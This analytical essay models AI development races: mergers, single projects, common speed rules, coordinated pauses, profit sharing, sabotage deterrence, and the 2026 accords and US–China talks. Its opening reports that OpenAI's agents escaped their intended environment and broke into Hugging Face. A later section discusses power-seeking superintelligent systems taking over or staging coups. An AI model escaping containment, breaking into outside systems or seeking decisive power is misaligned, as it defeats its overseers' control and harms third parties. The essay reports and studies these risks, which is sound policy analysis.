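The companies' conduct in 2026 gives mixed evidence. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, three days before Pachocki's warning. Competition may have hurried the release, or OpenAI may have thought the model safe enough. Earlier, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So competition did not prevent every unilateral slowdown, although a partial pause after a public accident is much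 easier to justify than a long one before any accident.

Companies' public statements can also be compared with their lobbying. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, wrote on X that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Such audits would presumably apply to OpenAI's American competitors too, so fear of falling behind them doesn't easily explain the opposition.

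## Changing the number of contenders, the prize or the rules

A government can reduce the number of contenders in a race by approving a merger, gathering its country's developers into one project or denying rivals the chips they need. Whether this makes a disaster less likely depends on how many contenders remain and which ones are removed.

### Mergers and single projects

Cutting the number of developers from three to two lowers the probability of disaster from 75 to 53 percent in Gan's main case, in which each developer counts only its own part of the hazard. In Polborn's model, in which only the least restrained competitor matters, the same change raises the risk slightly, from 40 to 42 percent when the contest is highly decisive.

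In both models, one developer is safer than several. In Gan's model, the risk with a lone developer is only 6 percent. In Polborn's model, a lone developer wins the prize however cautious it is, so it has no reason to take risks.

Gan's comparison holds each developer's computing power fixed, so it describes one developer dropping out, not two pooling their chips. The effect of a merger depends on which developers merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, everyone knows this, and enmity is 0.5. Under the rule of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's lead of 0.2 lets it choose a safety level of 0.4, for a 60 percent risk. If the leader buys the second team and gains no capability from it, its lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 40 percent. If the second and third teams merge instead and reach 0.95, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 90 percent, although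 two teams remain in both cases.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues favour reducing the number of competitors and giving the remaining firms extra support, so that they can pursue both safety and speed. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they also see merit in a government-sponsored project that puts safety first. This would add a competitor, but it might encourage private firms to be more cautious.

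Export controls remove contenders without their consent. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions could lengthen the American lead, but they also give China some of the motive to act early that Copeland attributes to declining powers.

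### One centre of power or several

A single project may avoid a race and still end with one person or group in control of everything, perhaps through an AI-enabled coup.

Gan's figures can be used to estimate how large that danger would have to be to outweigh the benefit. The estimate assumes that misuse of a single project's power would be as bad as a disaster and, in rivalry's favor, that three rivals could never misuse theirs. If three racing developers run a 75 percent risk, the single project is safer overall as long as the chance of misuse is below about 73 percent. In Gan's milder case, where racing carries a 25 percent risk and a lone developer's risk is about 4 percent, the limit is about 22 percent. So disagreements about single projects may come from different estimates of how dangerous the race is.

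The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for several centres of power in their draft *The Polarity Problem*. They are concerned with superintelligent AI systems that pursue power themselves, rather than with companies. Suppose each such system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

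This assumes that the systems turn out well or badly independently. If each of ten independent systems has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. If developers train all ten by the same method, the systems could all fail together, and the chance could stay close to 10 percent.

A friendly minority also needs bargaining power. If two hostile blocs each hold 45 percent of the strength and the friendly systems hold 10, neither bloc can form a majority against the other without the friendly systems. If the hostile blocs hold 60 and 30 percent, the friendly systems can't change the outcome.

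Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that lasting conflict among the systems could kill people as bystanders, and that frequent conflict might make a single roll of the dice the better choice. Their preference for several centres is tentative. I think the case is stronger for human institutions than for AI systems, because human officials depend on other people's cooperation and have some experience of living with rivals.<br>

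Several centres of power may not last. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the first system to develop takes over if it can prepare an attack before the second has appeared and prepared a defence. If the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare, it is ready on day 18, before an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If it is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days to prepare, the attack is ready before the second system exists. Having more development projects tends to shorten the lag, so a merger could make a single winner more likely even if several competitors remain.

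### A common rule on speed

A shared rule limits all contenders at once without changing their number. In Gan's version, every developer must devote the same share of its computing power to making its systems more capable, so none falls behind by slowing down.

| Three developers in Gan's main case | Computing power for capability research | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
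| One slows almost to a stop | 35% for each of the other two | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety but choose their own speed | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The 6 percent result requires a takeoff period of 69 months instead of 18, in which developers almost stop capability research. A government that would tolerate only a year's delay gets less than half of the benefit. As the third row also shows, a rule that raises safety spending from its normal 5 percent to 25 percent helps less than one might expect, because developers respond to the lower danger by racing faster.

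All these figures depend on the assumed 75 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. The rule also maximises the developers' expected payoff, so people outside the industry, who would share the disaster but not the profits, might want a stricter rule.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that developers pause only when a test finds dangerous capabilities in one of their models. The others then pause related work too, so a developer can report a bad result without falling behind. More participating developers would mean more frequent pauses. If each developer had an independent 10 percent chance of failing a test each year, three developers would face at least one pause in 27 percent of years, and nine would in 61 percent.

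### What one developer can achieve alone

When one of the three developers in Gan's model slows almost to a stop, risk falls about 27 percent as much as it would if the same limit applied to all three. The other two slow down somewhat, but they still compete with each other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, competitors respond to one firm's credible commitment to caution by slowing down, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that how rivals respond to a small act of restraint depends on the number of developers, N, and the size of the prize. Rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each developer keeps if it loses, and speed up if it is worth less. That threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four.

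When one developer holds back, its rivals' chances of winning improve. In a small field, a rival that was already fairly likely to win then has less need to speed up, but in a large field, a rival that had little chance now has more reason to. Setting an example of restraint may therefore work best when there are few competitors.

### Publishing every finding

Gan also considers what would happen if every developer published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would bear the full hazard of its own work. Developers would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone setting a limit.

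In practice, publication would fall short of this. A developer that released its findings three months late would have a three-month lead, which in Gan's main case raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 39 percent. Developers would also keep some research private. Foreign rivals could read whatever domestic developers published, which might turn a distant follower into a contender. The model doesn't include foreign rivals, and it assumes that everyone publishes. A developer that published alone would give away its lead and learn nothing from its rivals in return.

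### Sharing the prize

Contenders have less reason to race if losing is nearly as good as winning. When Gan halves the winner's share of the industry's value, the risk with three developers falls from 75 to 49 percent.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the race model of Armstrong and colleagues to study what happens if developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit. In that model, sharing lowers enmity, but it must be more generous to remove the risk when there are more teams. If no team knows its capability and μ is 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk with two teams, but only reduces it from 80 to 60 percent with five. To remove it with five teams, each team would have to value a rival's victory 80 percent as much as its own.

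A court can enforce a promise to share profits, but it can't enforce one against an actor that holds decisive power. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem that Fearon identified in preventive war. Sharing is more credible if rivals arrange it before anyone wins, for example by owning part of each other's companies or jointly controlling the computers that run the most capable systems.

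### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a different way to deter bids for decisive power in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first through espionage and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

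In the gamble from the first section, sabotage that merely stopped the project would not deter anyone, because it would remove the contender's chance of causing a disaster along with its chance of winning. To deter, sabotage must leave the contender worse off than if it had not tried. If losing the data centres would set the contender back by 0.1, as much as it expects to gain from an undisturbed attempt, a sabotage risk above 50 percent is enough.

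Adding rivals has two opposing effects on the risk that one of them sabotages the project. If each would independently stop it with probability 0.3, the chance that it is stopped is 30 percent with one rival and 76 percent with four. But with more rivals, each may leave the sabotage to the others, since the saboteur alone may face retaliation. If this lowered each rival's probability to 0.1, the chance with four rivals would be only 34 percent.

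The opportunities for false alarms grow faster than the number of contenders. If each contender watches all the others, two contenders have two chances to misjudge a rival's project, and five have 20. If each of those chances carries a 5 percent risk per year of an unjustified attack, the risk of at least one such attack in a year is about 10 percent with two contenders and 64 percent with five. A victim with four rivals may also not know which one attacked it. The proposal therefore seems best suited to two states that can see each other's data centres, and poorly suited to a world with many hidden projects.

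Published criticism concentrates on the comparison with nuclear weapons, which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when nobody can be sure how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on that uncertainty. A state may miss the warning signs and act too late, or misread them and start a conflict without cause.

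### The attempts of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing American AI development. Under one of them, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. In the worked example that Gan borrows, this proposal reduces the probability of disaster from 75 to about 40 percent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Of these proposals, only coordinating the industry's pace would directly limit speed, and no company can do that alone.

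On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as before. But his model doesn't measure how well audits work, and an unfavourable audit might delay a release.

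In early December, most of the oversight arrangements in the accord did not yet exist. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If they tried to agree on the speed of AI development in such a forum, they might face legal obstacles, because agreements among rivals to hold back are generally suspect under competition law.

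The United States and China agreed in September to meet for a dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in control. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but he did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

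Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control. The two leaders also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The military agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but it leaves both countries free to race each other in AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with their competition.

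| Attempt | Does it limit speed? | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's cap on risk | Indirectly, if a government adopts it | American developers |
| Amodei's proposal | Only through industry coordination | Anthropic and OpenAI, for the evaluators only |
| White House Accord | No, it audits safety | Five American developers and Nvidia |
| US–China dialogue | No, it covers testing and incidents | The two governments |

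None of these covers every contender. In June, Epoch AI's scores placed nine developers, five American and four Chinese, within about a year of the leader. Of these, only the American developers signed the accord. The dialogue includes China's government, but the announced plans contain no commitments by Chinese companies. Neither arrangement would restrain a third state or a group inside one of the companies.

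### Why agreement gets harder with numbers

The more members an agreement has, the more likely at least one is to break it, and the harder it is to check compliance. If nine members each inspected all the others, they would carry out 72 inspections, compared with two for a pair. A shared inspectorate would need only nine, but all the members would have to trust it with their secrets.

One defector can undo much of the benefit, and it may gain more when the others are more cautious. In Gan's main case, a developer with a secret one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time instead of 33 percent. That raises what it expects to receive, if no disaster occurs, by about a third. Once the others suspect a defection, they have a reason to speed up too.

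A short pause, though, has to include only the contenders that could overtake its members before it ends. By Epoch AI's figures for June, a six-month pause would have needed four companies, all American, while a one-year pause would have needed at least nine, in two rival countries. Developers further behind would use each pause to catch up, so the next agreement would have to cover more contenders.
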